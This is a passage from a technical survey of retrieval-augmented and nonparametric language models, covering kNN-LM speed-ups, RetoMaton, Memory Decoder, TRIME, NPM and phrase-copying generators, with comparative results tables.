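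Adaptive retrieval skips the searches least likely to help. On WikiText-103, the neighbours gave the true token at least as high a probability as the base model did for only 39% of tokens. A small network predicts λ from inputs that include the query vector, the base model's confidence and the number of different words that have followed the last few tokens in the training text. A penalty during training pushes λ towards zero, and the program then skips a chosen share of searches, starting with those with the lowest λ. Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right searches to skip rather than from better λ values on the rest. Training the network to classify each search as helpful or not worked no better than skipping at random.

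Greedy merging shrinks the store. For each entry, the program looks up its nearest neighbours, merges those with the same next token into it, and keeps a count of how many entries it has absorbed. At prediction time, the program multiplies the entry's weight by this count. In the Middlemarch example, merging the two "George" entries into the closer one would raise that token's share from 0.693 to 0.767, because the program would treat the farther entry as if it were equally close. This error is smaller when the merged entries lie close together, so the method merges an entry only with its nearest neighbours.

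Other ways of shrinking the store did worse. Replacing groups of entries with their averages cut the store to 20% of its size, but the result was worse than having no lookup. Deleting entries at random worked better than either averaging or deleting the entries that searches rarely returned.

The simplest way to make the lookup more efficient was to shorten the keys with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the results for keys of 512 numbers. On WikiText-103, keys of 256 numbers also worked, but with fewer than 128 the kNN-LM was worse than the base model.

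| System | WikiText-103: perplexity | WikiText-103: tokens per second | Legal text: perplexity | Legal text: tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.66 | 3,847 | 106.56 | 27,800 |
| kNN-LM | 16.65 | 277 | 12.64 | 1,052 |
| Skipping searches | 16.67 | 530 | 12.74 | 1,290 |
| Merging 40% of entries away | 16.86 | 446 | 13.33 | 1,451 |
| Shorter keys | 16.40 | 991 | 11.59 | 3,420 |
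| All three | 16.67 | 1,835 | 12.29 | 5,708 |

Together, the three methods made the kNN-LM 6.6 times as fast on WikiText-103 with almost no change in perplexity. It still ran at less than half the base model's speed there, and at about a fifth of the base model's speed on legal text.

Skipping searches saved little time on legal text. The neighbours did at least as well as the news-trained base model 76% of the time, so the program could skip only 10% of searches, compared with 50% on WikiText-103. Merging entries also raised perplexity more than it did on WikiText-103, probably because the legal store had only 19 million entries and so less repetition. Fine-tuning the base model on the legal text gave a perplexity of 8.61 at full speed, better than any version of the lookup. In a case like this, a store is therefore worth using only if it has some other advantage, such as easy updates.

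### Following a passage instead of searching again

Once a search has found a useful passage, the next token often comes from the same passage. Alon, Xu and colleagues used this pattern to build RetoMaton, a kNN-LM that skips most searches (*Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval*, 2022).

Each datastore entry gets a pointer to the entry after it in the text. Suppose a search returns the stored context "The novel Emma was written by", whose value is "Jane", and the model then writes "Jane". The program follows the pointer to the next entry, whose value is "Austen", without searching again.

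Pointers alone can only retrace stored passages. To allow new combinations, RetoMaton groups entries with similar keys into clusters of about 100, and entries in a cluster share their pointers. In one of the paper's examples, the stored sentences are "The U.S. president is Joe Biden" and "The 46th president of the U.S. is Joseph Robinette Biden". Shared pointers let the program follow the opening of the second sentence with the ending of the first.

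The program follows many such paths at once. At each step it drops the paths whose next token differs from the one the model generated. It weights the entries on the remaining paths by their distance from the current query, as kNN-LM does, and mixes the result with the base model's prediction. When the number of paths falls below a set minimum, it runs a new search, and this minimum controls the balance between speed and accuracy.

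On WikiText-103, RetoMaton skipped 81% of the searches without raising perplexity above that of kNN-LM. If following pointers took no time, the timings above suggest that RetoMaton would run at about 1,100 tokens a second, four times as fast as plain kNN-LM. Alon and colleagues counted skipped searches instead of measuring speed, which varies with hardware, but they found that the time saved rose roughly in proportion to the share of searches skipped.

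RetoMaton also improved predictions when it searched at every step and added the entries its pointers had reached. Perplexity fell from 16.65 to 16.08 on WikiText-103 and from 12.34 to 10.49 on legal text, probably because an entry that continues a matching passage is more likely to be right than an ordinary neighbour. The gain also held for a base model already fine-tuned on the legal text:

| System on legal text | Search at every token | Half the searches skipped |
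|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no store | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| With kNN-LM | 7.93 | 8.25 |
| With adaptive retrieval | 7.81 | 7.91 |
| With RetoMaton | 7.10 | 7.15 |

RetoMaton suits legal text because legal text is repetitive. In the legal collection, 62% of the five-token sequences in the validation text also occurred in the training text, compared with 21% for WikiText-103. On WikiText-103, RetoMaton followed one passage for more than 200 tokens after a single search, because two articles about silent films from 1910 share most of a paragraph. The method saves time but doesn't reduce storage, since it keeps every entry.

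### Spreading the vectors out

Clustering saves less time when the clusters differ greatly in size. Transformers tend to produce vectors that crowd into a small part of the space, so a few clusters hold many of the keys. Queries come from the same network and often fall in those large clusters, which take longest to search.

Tokarchuk and colleagues dealt with this in translation by changing the network that produces the keys. They trained its last layers for another 5,000 steps, adding a term to the training objective that favours vectors pointing in many different directions but does not constrain their lengths. They then built the store with the adjusted network.

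The imbalance score is the number of clusters times the sum of the squared shares of keys in each cluster. Two equal clusters score 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, the lowest possible value, while a 90–10 split scores 2 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64. For a store of legal translations, the score fell from 27.7 to 7.8.

| Translation task | Keys in store (millions) | Speed without a store | With a store | With a store and spread-out vectors |
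|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English news | 21 | 75 | 12 | 53 |
| German–English, law | 18.4 | 90 | 17 | 41 |
| German–English, medicine | 5.7 | 91 | 55 | 62 |
| German–English, IT | 3.1 | 70 | 51 | 55 |

Translation quality rose slightly, from 32.4 to 32.6 BLEU for Romanian–English. The speed-up was large only for the two bigger stores, and part of it came from the extra training alone. On validation text from the law domain, extra training without the new term raised the speed from 16 to 28 tokens per second, and adding the term raised it to 40. Tokarchuk and colleagues did not test keys longer than 1,024 numbers, so the effect on current large models is unknown.

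### Training a network to replace the store

A small network can learn to do what the lookup does, which is to turn a context vector into next-token probabilities. Chiang and colleagues, whose network of this kind beat the lookup on Macondo, also tried one on WikiText. It took up less than 4% of the store's space. Mixing in its predictions lowered perplexity to 18.68, about 45% of the way to what the full lookup achieved.

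That network learned from single next tokens. Memory Decoder, by Cao and colleagues, learns from the kNN distributions. The researchers build a datastore, search it once for every token of the training text and save the resulting probabilities. Each search leaves out the token's own entry, which would otherwise give the answer away. They then train a small transformer with the objective

loss = β · KL(kNN distribution, memory's distribution) + (1 − β) · (−log p(true next token))

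The first term trains the transformer to imitate the lookup, and the second is the usual training objective. With β at 0.5, the two terms have equal weight. After training, the store is no longer needed. The memory reads the same text as the base model, and the program averages their predictions with a fixed weight, as kNN-LM does.

Cao and colleagues tested a memory of 124 million weights with four sizes of GPT-2 on WikiText-103. As a control, they replaced the memory with a model of the same size trained on the same text in the usual way.

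| Base model | Alone | With kNN lookup | With ordinary small model | With Memory Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 15.95 | 13.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.29 | 12.95 | 14.26 | 12.25 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.80 | 12.21 | 13.13 | 11.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 12.30 | 10.93 |

Most of the improvement comes from mixing in any small model trained on the text. Training that model to imitate the lookup lowers perplexity by a further 1.4 to 2.6 points. The resulting memory beat the lookup it replaces. For the smaller base models, one likely reason is that the memory's training data came from a store built with GPT-2 XL, whereas a lookup must use keys from its own base model. Training the whole base model further gave even lower perplexity for GPT-2 large (11.10) and XL (10.16).

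Memory Decoder took 1.28 times as long as the base model alone, compared with 2.17 times for the kNN-LM. A single memory works with any base model that splits text into the same tokens. A memory with 0.5 billion weights lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average perplexity on medical, financial and legal text from 5.85 to 3.46.

The evidence on practical tasks is weaker. Memory Decoder raised average accuracy across nine classification tasks from 67.5% to 69.8%, but about three quarters of that gain came from a single task, where correct answers rose from 23 to 32 out of 56 (41.1% to 57.1%).

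Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, trained a simpler network on a datastore of 5 billion Wikipedia tokens. Its only input is the hidden vector the base model has already computed, which it turns into a next-token distribution. A memory of a billion weights takes up 4 GB, compared with about 40 TB for the full datastore. That is less than one byte per stored token, so the network keeps only a summary of the store. With this memory, the model generated text six times as fast as a kNN-LM with shortened keys, and its speed does not depend on the size of the corpus.

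With Mistral-7B, the average score on five question-answering tests rose from 32.1 to 36.1. The kNN lookup reached 32.6 and retrieval in the prompt 33.4.

A later test found much smaller gains. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, put 38,627 questions to the same base model, from five datasets of which four are the same. They counted the wrong answers that each memory corrected and the right answers that it spoiled:

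| Memory | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Memory | 633 | 482 | +0.39 |
| Memory Decoder | 124 | 138 | −0.04 |
| ResMem (their own) | 704 | 381 | +0.84 |

Han and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used one mixing weight for all the questions, whereas the original tests tuned it for each task. Even when they tuned the weight for each dataset, MLP Memory gained only 0.4 to 0.7 points in exact-match score.

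They trace part of the problem to the kNN distributions that the memories are trained to imitate. At 87% of positions, the kNN distribution put at least 95% of its probability on a single token, while the base model was that confident at only 22%. A network that imitates such a distribution becomes overconfident too. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, and the memory puts all its probability on the wrong one. Mixing at λ = 0.3 gives the right token 0.42 and the wrong one 0.51, so the wrong token becomes the more likely prediction.

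ResMem uses no vector store. Before training, the base model reads passages found by keyword search, and the memory learns how those passages change its predictions. For a 74.6-million-token sample of Wikipedia, the files needed to prepare the training data shrank from 602 GiB to 32 GiB.

The other methods still have to build a datastore and search it once for every training token. Wei, Cao and colleagues did this for 207 billion tokens in *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026). The searches alone would have taken 22 years at the roughly 300 searches a second implied by the timings above. To speed this up, they shortened the keys from 4,096 numbers to 256, split the index into parts and ran the search on many graphics cards at once.

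Adding the largest memory, with 6.9 billion weights, to a base model of 410 million weights raised the average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3. An ordinary model with 12 billion weights scored 37.2. But the researchers started the memory from an ordinary model of 6.9 billion weights that scores 36.3 by itself, so most of the gain comes from adding a much larger language model.

### What goes with the store

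A network that imitates the lookup returns only probabilities, with no entries that point to documents, so nobody can trace a prediction back to its source. Adding a document requires further training, and removing one requires rebuilding the training data and retraining the network, because the distributions saved for other documents may also draw on the deleted text.

The memory can also still reproduce some of the stored text. In 2026, Wei and colleagues tested this on 1,024 examples from a biology training set. Given the start of an answer, the memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same text in the usual way. When the researchers hid a four-word phrase, the memory restored it exactly in 56.5% of cases, compared with 22.6% for the other model. They describe this as stronger "traceability" to the training data, but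 a copied phrase does not identify the document it came from, and the memory no longer has an entry to delete.

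## How can a model fill in words with no fixed vocabulary?

NPM, a masked model that Min and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no fixed vocabulary, so it can fill a gap only with a phrase copied from its datastore. Memory Decoder and MLP Memory, by contrast, keep a fixed vocabulary and discard the datastore.

This works only if the network's vectors are good enough for the search to succeed by itself. kNN-LM uses vectors from a network that learned only to score a vocabulary, and they work well alongside the base model's predictions but badly without them. On nine classification tasks, GPT-2 large averaged 73.4% with a nearest-neighbour lookup, while the neighbours alone averaged 49.3%. NPM therefore learns to search during training, with a method that builds on an earlier system, TRIME.

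### Training with a memory in place

Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, designed TRIME so that the model looks up text while it is still learning. TRIME keeps its output vectors, but a token's score also counts the stored contexts that the token followed:

p(w | c) ∝ exp(f(c) · o(w)) + Σ exp(g(c) · g(c_j) / √d), summed over stored contexts c_j followed by w

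Here f(c) is the hidden vector for the context c, o(w) is the output vector of token w, and g(c) is the slightly earlier vector that kNN-LM uses for its keys. The vector g(c) has d entries, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range.

Suppose the output vectors for a three-token vocabulary give "Charles" a score of 1, "George" 0 and "Mary" −1. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so "George" has a probability of 0.24. If the memory holds one context followed by "George", with a similarity of 2, that context adds e² = 7.39 to the total for "George" and raises its probability to 0.73. With a similarity of −2, it adds only 0.14, and the probability is 0.27. A close match therefore raises the probability more than a poor one does, without any mixing weight λ.

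Searching a full datastore during training would be impractical, because every training step changes the network and makes all the stored keys out of date. Zhong and colleagues instead used the rest of the batch, the group of passages a network processes before each adjustment of its weights, as the memory. The vectors for these passages are always up to date, and training can adjust them along with the vector for the current context. Each step moves contexts with the same next word closer together and pushes other contexts away, a method called contrastive training.

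Training batches should contain similar passages, because at test time a search of a large datastore returns contexts that resemble the current one. Zhong and colleagues therefore grouped passages that share many words, using BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by keywords. They also found that the model relied on earlier words in its own passage instead of the other passages. To prevent this, they left the passage's own words out of the memory 90% of the time.

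They measured the effect of each choice with a small model of 7 million weights on the validation part of WikiText-103:

| Training method | Perplexity with a datastore |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.50 |
| Random passages in each batch | 45.71 |
| No adjustment of the memory's vectors | 45.15 |
| Model's own passage always in the memory | 54.33 |

With the 247-million-weight design from the 2019 kNN-LM experiments, the results on test text were:

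| System | Memory at test time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 18.70 |
| Ordinary transformer with a cache | Current text | 18.26 |
| TRIME | Current text | 17.76 |
| kNN-LM with a cache | Current text and datastore | 16.23 |
| TRIME | Current text, earlier parts of the document and datastore | 15.41 |

Training with a memory roughly doubled the gain from looking back at the current text, from 0.44 to 0.94 points. The gain from a datastore also depended on how the model was trained. When searching the datastore on validation text, a model trained with only its own passage as memory reached 17.40, compared with 15.51 for the model trained on grouped passages.

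The improvement was largest for rare words. For words that occur ten times or fewer, perplexity on validation text was 240 for the ordinary transformer, 196 for kNN-LM with a cache and 172 for TRIME with a datastore. For words that occur more than 10,000 times, kNN-LM and TRIME both had a perplexity of about 3.1. TRIME also adapted better to a new domain. When a model trained on Wikipedia predicted books using a datastore built from books, perplexity was 32.87 for kNN-LM and 27.84 for TRIME.

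TRIME still slowed down when it used a datastore, processing 300 tokens a second, the same as kNN-LM, compared with 3,600 without one. It also still needed a mixing weight λ for the full datastore. Similarity scores are distributed differently in a large store than in a training batch, so Zhong and colleagues got better results by mixing in a separate kNN distribution.

### Finding a phrase by its two ends

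NPM drops the first term of the TRIME formula, which uses the output vectors, and keeps only the sum over stored text. It also works with phrases instead of single tokens, so the number of tokens in a gap does not have to be set in advance.

An NPM key encodes a token as it appears in its passage, using the words on both sides, whereas a kNN-LM key encodes the text before the token.

Storing a vector for every phrase would take too much space. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia of August 2019 as a datastore, and it contains 810 million tokens and about 8 billion phrases of up to ten tokens. NPM therefore stores one vector per token and represents a phrase by the vectors of its first and last tokens. This technique comes from DensePhrases, a question-answering system described in *Learning Dense Representations of Phrases at Scale* (2020). DensePhrases learned from reading-comprehension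 questions, whereas NPM learns from unlabeled text.

Take the sentence "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___". The program puts two masks in the gap, one for the start of the missing phrase and one for the end. The network reads the whole sentence and produces a vector at each mask. The program then runs two searches:

1. The start vector retrieves the tokens that look most like the beginning of the answer. These should include the first piece of "Thessaloniki" in the passage that calls Saint Demetrius the patron saint of that city.
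2. The end vector retrieves the tokens that look most like the end of the answer. These should include the fourth and last piece of "Thessaloniki" in the same passage.

The program then lists candidate phrases. A candidate is any run of tokens, up to a maximum length, that begins at a token from the first search or ends at a token from the second. "Thessaloniki" therefore becomes a candidate even if only one of the searches finds it. Each occurrence gets the score

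exp(start similarity + end similarity)

The program adds up the scores of all occurrences of the same phrase and fills the gap with the phrase that has the highest total. Suppose the candidates have these similarities:

| Candidate | Occurrences | Start similarity | End similarity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki | 1 | 3 | 3 | 403 |
| First piece of "Thessaloniki" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
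| Athens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 164 |

"Thessaloniki" wins, although "Athens" occurs more often. The first piece alone starts well but ends badly, so it scores low.

Min and colleagues give this version of the score in their appendix. The formula in their main text adds the two exponentials instead. In this example, "Athens" would then win with a score of 44, ahead of "Thessaloniki" with 20.1 + 20.1 = 40 and the first piece with 21. Adding the exponentials lets a candidate score highly from one end alone, whereas adding the similarities before taking the exponential favours phrases that match at both ends.

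### Learning to match starts and ends

Min and colleagues started NPM from the weights of RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and trained it further on 13 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. Both NPM and RoBERTa have 354 million parameters. During training, the rest of the batch stands in for the datastore, as in TRIME.

A training example is only useful if the answer occurs elsewhere in the batch. The program looks for spans that two or more passages share, and masks some of them. In one of the paper's examples, it masks "2010", "the Seattle Seahawks" and "to the" in a passage about American football, because all three occur in another passage. Two masks replace each span, so the number of masks doesn't reveal how many tokens are missing. The program masks 15% of the tokens. It draws span lengths from a distribution in which each extra token halves the probability, so most masked spans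 are short.

The network then has to match the start mask with the start of the same phrase in other passages, and the end mask with its end. For "the Seattle Seahawks", the positives for the start mask are the occurrences of "the" that begin that exact phrase. All other tokens in the other passages are negatives, including the "the" in "the New England Patriots". The vector for "the" must therefore reflect the words that follow it, which is possible because the network reads in both directions.

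The loss for the start mask is

−log( Σ exp(s) over positives ÷ Σ exp(s) over positives and negatives )

where s is the similarity between the mask's vector and a token's vector. The loss for the end mask has the same form, and training minimises the sum of the two.

Suppose there are two positives with scores of 2 and 1, and two negatives that both score 0. The exponentials of the positive scores add up to 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11, and those of the negative scores add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The positives' share is 10.11/12.11 = 0.835, so the loss is −ln 0.835 = 0.18. If the weaker positive's score fell to 0, the loss would rise only to 0.21, because the stronger one supplies most of the total. This helps with a span such as "2010", which can occur in two passages for unrelated reasons, because the network can match the mask with the relevant occurrence without matching it closely with every other one.

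Real batches are much harder because each has up to about 131,000 tokens (512 passages of up to 256 tokens), and nearly all of them are negatives. If every negative scored 0, a single positive would need a score of about 13.4 to reduce the loss to 0.18.

Min and colleagues grouped passages from the same document, because grouping them with BM25, as TRIME did, would have taken a lot of computation for billions of tokens. Two occurrences of a phrase in one document usually mean the same thing, so there are fewer false matches. The other words in the document are on the same topic, which makes them harder negatives than random text.

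Removing the output layer also saves memory during training. Doubling the vocabulary would increase RoBERTa's training memory by 50% but leave NPM's unchanged. Min and colleagues suggest that a much larger vocabulary might improve NPM, though they did not test this.

### What NPM could do in 2022

Min and colleagues tested NPM on 16 tasks without any worked examples in the input. Nine were classification tasks similar to those on which Shi and colleagues tested GPT-2 with a lookup. The averages were:

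| System | Weights | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPM | 354 million | 76.4 |
| GPT-2 large with a nearest-neighbour lookup | 774 million | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 354 million | 72.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 69.5 |

The comparison with RoBERTa is the closest, because the two networks have the same design and size. But NPM had the advantage of more training text and a searchable datastore of 15 to 126 million tokens chosen to suit the task, such as a collection of reviews. Four worked examples were enough to put GPT-3 ahead of NPM on film reviews, with 93.6% in one published test against 87.2% for NPM.

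Some of NPM's gain came from distinguishing different meanings of the same word. RoBERTa classified a review as positive whether "cheap" meant inexpensive or badly made, while NPM got both right. In a topic test, three sentences used "torch" to mean an infection, a lamp and a software library. RoBERTa classified all three as health, while a variant of NPM that retrieves single tokens classified them as health, travel and computers.

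The other seven tasks have open answers of any length, which ordinary masked models cannot handle. The table shows the share of exact-match answers on five of these tasks. "With passages" means that the model also read up to five passages that BM25 retrieved.

| Test | NPM | GPT-3 | GPT-3 with passages | T5 (3 billion weights) with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (completing facts) | 34.5 | 25.7 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
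| Google-RE (such as places of death) | 27.9 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 18.5 |
| KAMEL (a broader set of facts) | 15.6 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 32.2 | 49.0 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| Natural Questions | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 10.8 |

NPM did best on T-REx and Google-RE, where the task is to complete a statement, as in its training. It was well behind the others on quiz questions. Min and colleagues write that NPM consistently beats models 37 times its size on the last three tests. But in their results, T5, a Google model with less than nine times as many weights, did better on KAMEL and TriviaQA when it could read passages.

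NPM's lead over GPT-3 on T-REx and Google-RE grew with the number of tokens in the answer, and names that split into many tokens tend to be rare. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* found that neighbours predict rare tokens poorly, but it studied individual tokens and left whole phrases to future work, so the two findings don't conflict.

### Replacing the datastore

Min and colleagues tested whether NPM could keep up with changes in the world, using facts that had changed or first appeared in Wikipedia between 2019 and 2022. NPM answered 2.9% correctly with the 2019 Wikipedia as its datastore and 17.5% with the 2022 version, without further training. On facts that had not changed, accuracy was about the same with both versions (18.9% and 19.5%).

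Retrieving text into the prompt can also update a model's answers. A version of T5 with about twice as many weights as NPM rose from 3.0% to 20.1% on the changed facts when BM25 searched the newer Wikipedia. Any model with a replaceable store is therefore easy to update, even if it has a fixed vocabulary.

A stronger case for removing the vocabulary comes from a task in which the model translates the names of people, places and things by completing sentences such as "The Korean translation of Banpo Bridge is: ___". The task covers 15 languages other than English, most of which do not use the Latin alphabet. NPM averaged 52.4%, compared with 24.6% for OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights that was given retrieved passages. NPM had trained only on English text, but it could copy a Korean name from an English article because the words around the name showed what it was.

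The test measures copying more than translation, because Min and colleagues took the answers from the first paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia was also the datastore. In a further test, they gave every system a passage that contained the answer, and NPM scored 65.4% while the larger OPT-13B scored 33.0%.

A vocabulary with better coverage of other languages narrows the gap. mT5 XL, a multilingual model eleven times the size of NPM, scored 56.6% when given retrieved passages and 69.9% when given the correct passage. OPT-13B with retrieved passages also beat NPM in Polish, Czech and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet.

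### How much of this is nonparametric search?

In the open-answer tests, BM25 first picked three passages from Wikipedia by keyword, and NPM then compared its start and end vectors with only the tokens in those passages. Without the keyword step, accuracy on T-REx fell from 34.5% to 16.1%, about the same as a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights and no retrieval (16.4%).

Min and colleagues give two reasons. Keyword and vector search find different things, and with only three passages the program can compare every token exactly instead of relying on an approximate search. Either way, the results are weak evidence that a network can find facts in a large corpus by comparing vectors alone, but better evidence that NPM can do the last step, picking a phrase out of a passage. The translation test, which supplied the right passage, supports the same conclusion.

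The other limits are practical:

- **Storage:** The vectors for English Wikipedia take up 1.4 TB of disk, and searching them requires 70 GB of memory. At two bytes per weight, the network itself would take 0.7 GB and GPT-3 350 GB. NPM is 500 times smaller than GPT-3 only if the datastore does not count.
- **Speed:** On a classification task, NPM answered 7.6 questions a second, compared with 36 for RoBERTa. It was still much faster than larger models that read passages. On Natural Questions it answered 4.5 a second, while a model with 6.7 billion weights and nearly the same accuracy answered 0.12.
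- **Coverage:** Because NPM can only copy, it benefits from a larger store. Accuracy rose with the size of the store between 41 million and 810 million tokens, and Min and colleagues did not test larger ones.
- **Writing:** NPM fills gaps in a text that already exists. It has no procedure for writing a passage from scratch. Min and colleagues suggest that future work could extend it to generating text token by token or use it for editing.

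### What became of the approach

Later models perform better than the ones NPM beat. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (Kim and Ye, 2026) reports results on three of the same datasets for models with seven or eight billion weights, about twenty times the size of NPM. One of them, Dream, is a masked diffusion model. Such models can write text, which NPM could not, by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several steps.

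| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | 10.8 | 32.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 64.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with passages | 31.9 | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| Dream-7B | 14.9 | 36.7 | 30.4 |
| Dream-7B with passages | 35.9 | 72.7 | 29.7 |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies searched different collections of documents. On T-REx, Min and colleagues also gave equal weight to short and long answers. NPM's T-REx score still looks respectable for a small network, but the newer models score far higher on ordinary questions.

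Dream and similar models have a fixed vocabulary and take retrieved text in the prompt. As with choosing λ, they need a way to set how much that text affects predictions. Kim and Ye adjust this at each mask according to how much the passages shift the probabilities and how certain the new prediction is. For LLaDA, another masked diffusion model, this raised TriviaQA accuracy with passages from 44.8% to 67.7%. NPM avoided having to choose the number of masks for a gap by copying whole phrases. Researchers are still studying how diffusion models can choose it, as in *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026).

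Most work after NPM has added to the vocabulary instead of replacing it. Min's next system, in *SILO Language Models* (2023), used an ordinary transformer with either a kNN-LM lookup or retrieved text in the prompt, and left training a nonparametric distribution to future work. *Semiparametric Token-Sequence Co-Supervision* (2024) trains one model to predict both the next token from a vocabulary and the next sequence from a set of text vectors. In *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (2024), a second network turns phrases into vectors that the language model can treat as extra tokens. *Scaling the Vocabulary of Non-autoregressive Models for Efficient Generative Retrieval* (2024) also lets a model predict whole phrases, but it trains output weights for each phrase, so it needs no datastore.

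Stored text can also help a model while leaving prediction mainly to the base model. *SENSE* (2026) describes speeding up generation by drafting continuations from a datastore keyed by hidden vectors, like that of kNN-LM. *The COUNT* (2026) uses counts of short word sequences instead of vectors. These counts take up less space than the text itself and can adapt a model to a new domain without training.

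TRIME's idea of training with a memory has a more direct successor. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a second output layer that scores earlier positions in the current text instead of tokens in a vocabulary. They call the version of TRIME that uses only the current text the closest earlier model. The final prediction is again a weighted average:

p(w) = (1 − λ) · vocabulary(w) + λ · copy(w), where λ = c · (1 − s)

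The network computes λ separately for each token. It uses c to control whether it tries to copy, and s to cancel the attempt if no earlier position fits. For example, if c is 0.5 and s is 0.2, λ is 0.4.

Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. On documents unlike the training text, the copy layer lowered perplexity by 0.5 to 1.5 points for the largest models, and it added about 3% to the computation. Adding a cache to an already trained model, as was done in 2016, brought no gain, even after tuning. This supports Zhong and colleagues' finding that a transformer benefits much more from a short-term memory if it is trained with one.

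The copy layer can also work like a small datastore. In one test, the network processed each document separately and could use the documents to answer questions only through the copy layer's keys. The models were trained for this task, which required combining facts from two paragraphs, and answered 34% to 38% of the questions correctly even with 500 irrelevant paragraphs among the documents. The program can compute the keys once and reuse them for many questions. Unlike NPM, the system does not yet copy whole spans or search outside collections, which Godey and Artzi name as next steps.

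Godey and Artzi explain the gain with an idea that also motivated NPM, that a softmax over a vocabulary is a bottleneck. During training, the error signal has one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the output layer compresses it to the much shorter length of the hidden vector. According to their earlier paper, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), this removes 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude before it reaches the rest of the network. The copy layer gives the signal a second route, and most of the benefit disappeared when they blocked that route. The copy layer also did not improve models that read text as single bytes, whose vocabulary is smaller than the hidden vector.

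Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, disputes that the compression does harm. The part of the signal that does not reach the rest of the network still trains the output layer. Murugan reduced only the signal that passes into the network, leaving the predictions and the output layer's training unchanged. These experiments did not establish that the usual compression is harmful, and none of the extra signal routes Murugan tried reliably beat well-tuned standard training. This challenges the explanation for the copy layer's success, but not the measured gains.

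## How can a model copy whole phrases from a corpus?

NPM copies phrases only to fill a gap in existing text. Phrase-copying generators write from left to right, and at each step they append either a single token or a whole phrase from stored text.

kNN-LM also draws on stored passages, but it takes only one token from each neighbour. Suppose the nearest passage continues with "George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans". kNN-LM raises the probability of "George", the model writes it, and the program searches again. The next token may come from another passage, and nothing keeps the model on the phrase it has started. The words of a copied phrase fit together because they come from the same sentence. But the program has many more candidates to choose from, and one bad choice adds several wrong tokens at once.

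### Phrases and tokens as rival candidates

Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Is All You Need*, built the Copy Generator, which puts phrases and single tokens in one list of candidates. A network turns the text so far into a vector q, and each candidate has a vector v:

p(candidate | text) ∝ exp(q · v)

For a token, v is its ordinary output vector. For a phrase, a second network reads the document that contains it, and v concatenates the vectors of the phrase's first and last tokens, so the phrase's score is the sum of its start and end similarities, as in NPM. Unlike NPM, the Copy Generator keeps a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for places where no phrase fits. It also treats every occurrence of a phrase as a separate candidate, so a phrase gains nothing from occurring often if the program always takes the top candidate.

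One of the paper's examples starts with the text "The Dune film was released". The program appends "in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States" and then a phrase about the film's reception. It then takes "Before", "that" and a comma from the vocabulary and finishes with a phrase about the premiere. In total, it writes 33 words in six steps.

A large collection contains billions of phrases, too many to score at once. The program first finds the 1,024 documents closest in topic to the opening text and considers only their phrases. On WikiText-103, this left about 950,000 phrases on average, 19 times the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

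To prepare the training data, a program splits each document from left to right, at each step taking the longest run of tokens that also occurs in another document, or a single token if nothing matches. The network then learns to score the correct phrase above other phrases from the same source document and above every token in the vocabulary. It also trains on ordinary next-token prediction so that it can still write token by token.

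Lan and colleagues gave each system the first 32 tokens of WikiText-103 test articles and had it write the next 128. The table shows MAUVE, which is comparable only within one study because it depends on the settings:

| System | MAUVE, most probable choice | MAUVE, nucleus sampling | Time with sampling (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained further | 19.9 | 23.4 | 1.48 |
| kNN-LM | 19.9 | 22.5 | 10.42 |
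| RETRO | 21.2 | 22.9 | 4.51 |
| Copy Generator | 26.0 | 26.1 | 1.54 |

The Copy Generator had an advantage in size, with 248 million weights across its two networks compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Its time also excludes encoding the phrases beforehand.

Three graders compared continuations of 100 openings. They preferred the Copy Generator in 48% of cases and GPT-2 in 28%, with no preference in the rest. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also a much better result than kNN-LM's, on which editors were evenly split.

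The copied phrases are usually shorter than in the Dune example. With sampling, 43% of them were a single token, and the average length was about 2.2 tokens.

### Where to cut a sentence

The sentence "Flag burning sends a powerful message" has six words, and each of the five gaps between them can be a cut or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to divide it into phrases. Each phrase may occur in many documents. The Copy Generator picks one division by taking the longest match, whether or not the phrases make sense on their own.

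Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval is Accurate Generation*, a different team from the one behind Memory Decoder, looked for better training targets. They started with rules:

- A phrase must be a grammatical unit of two to ten words, as identified by a parser.
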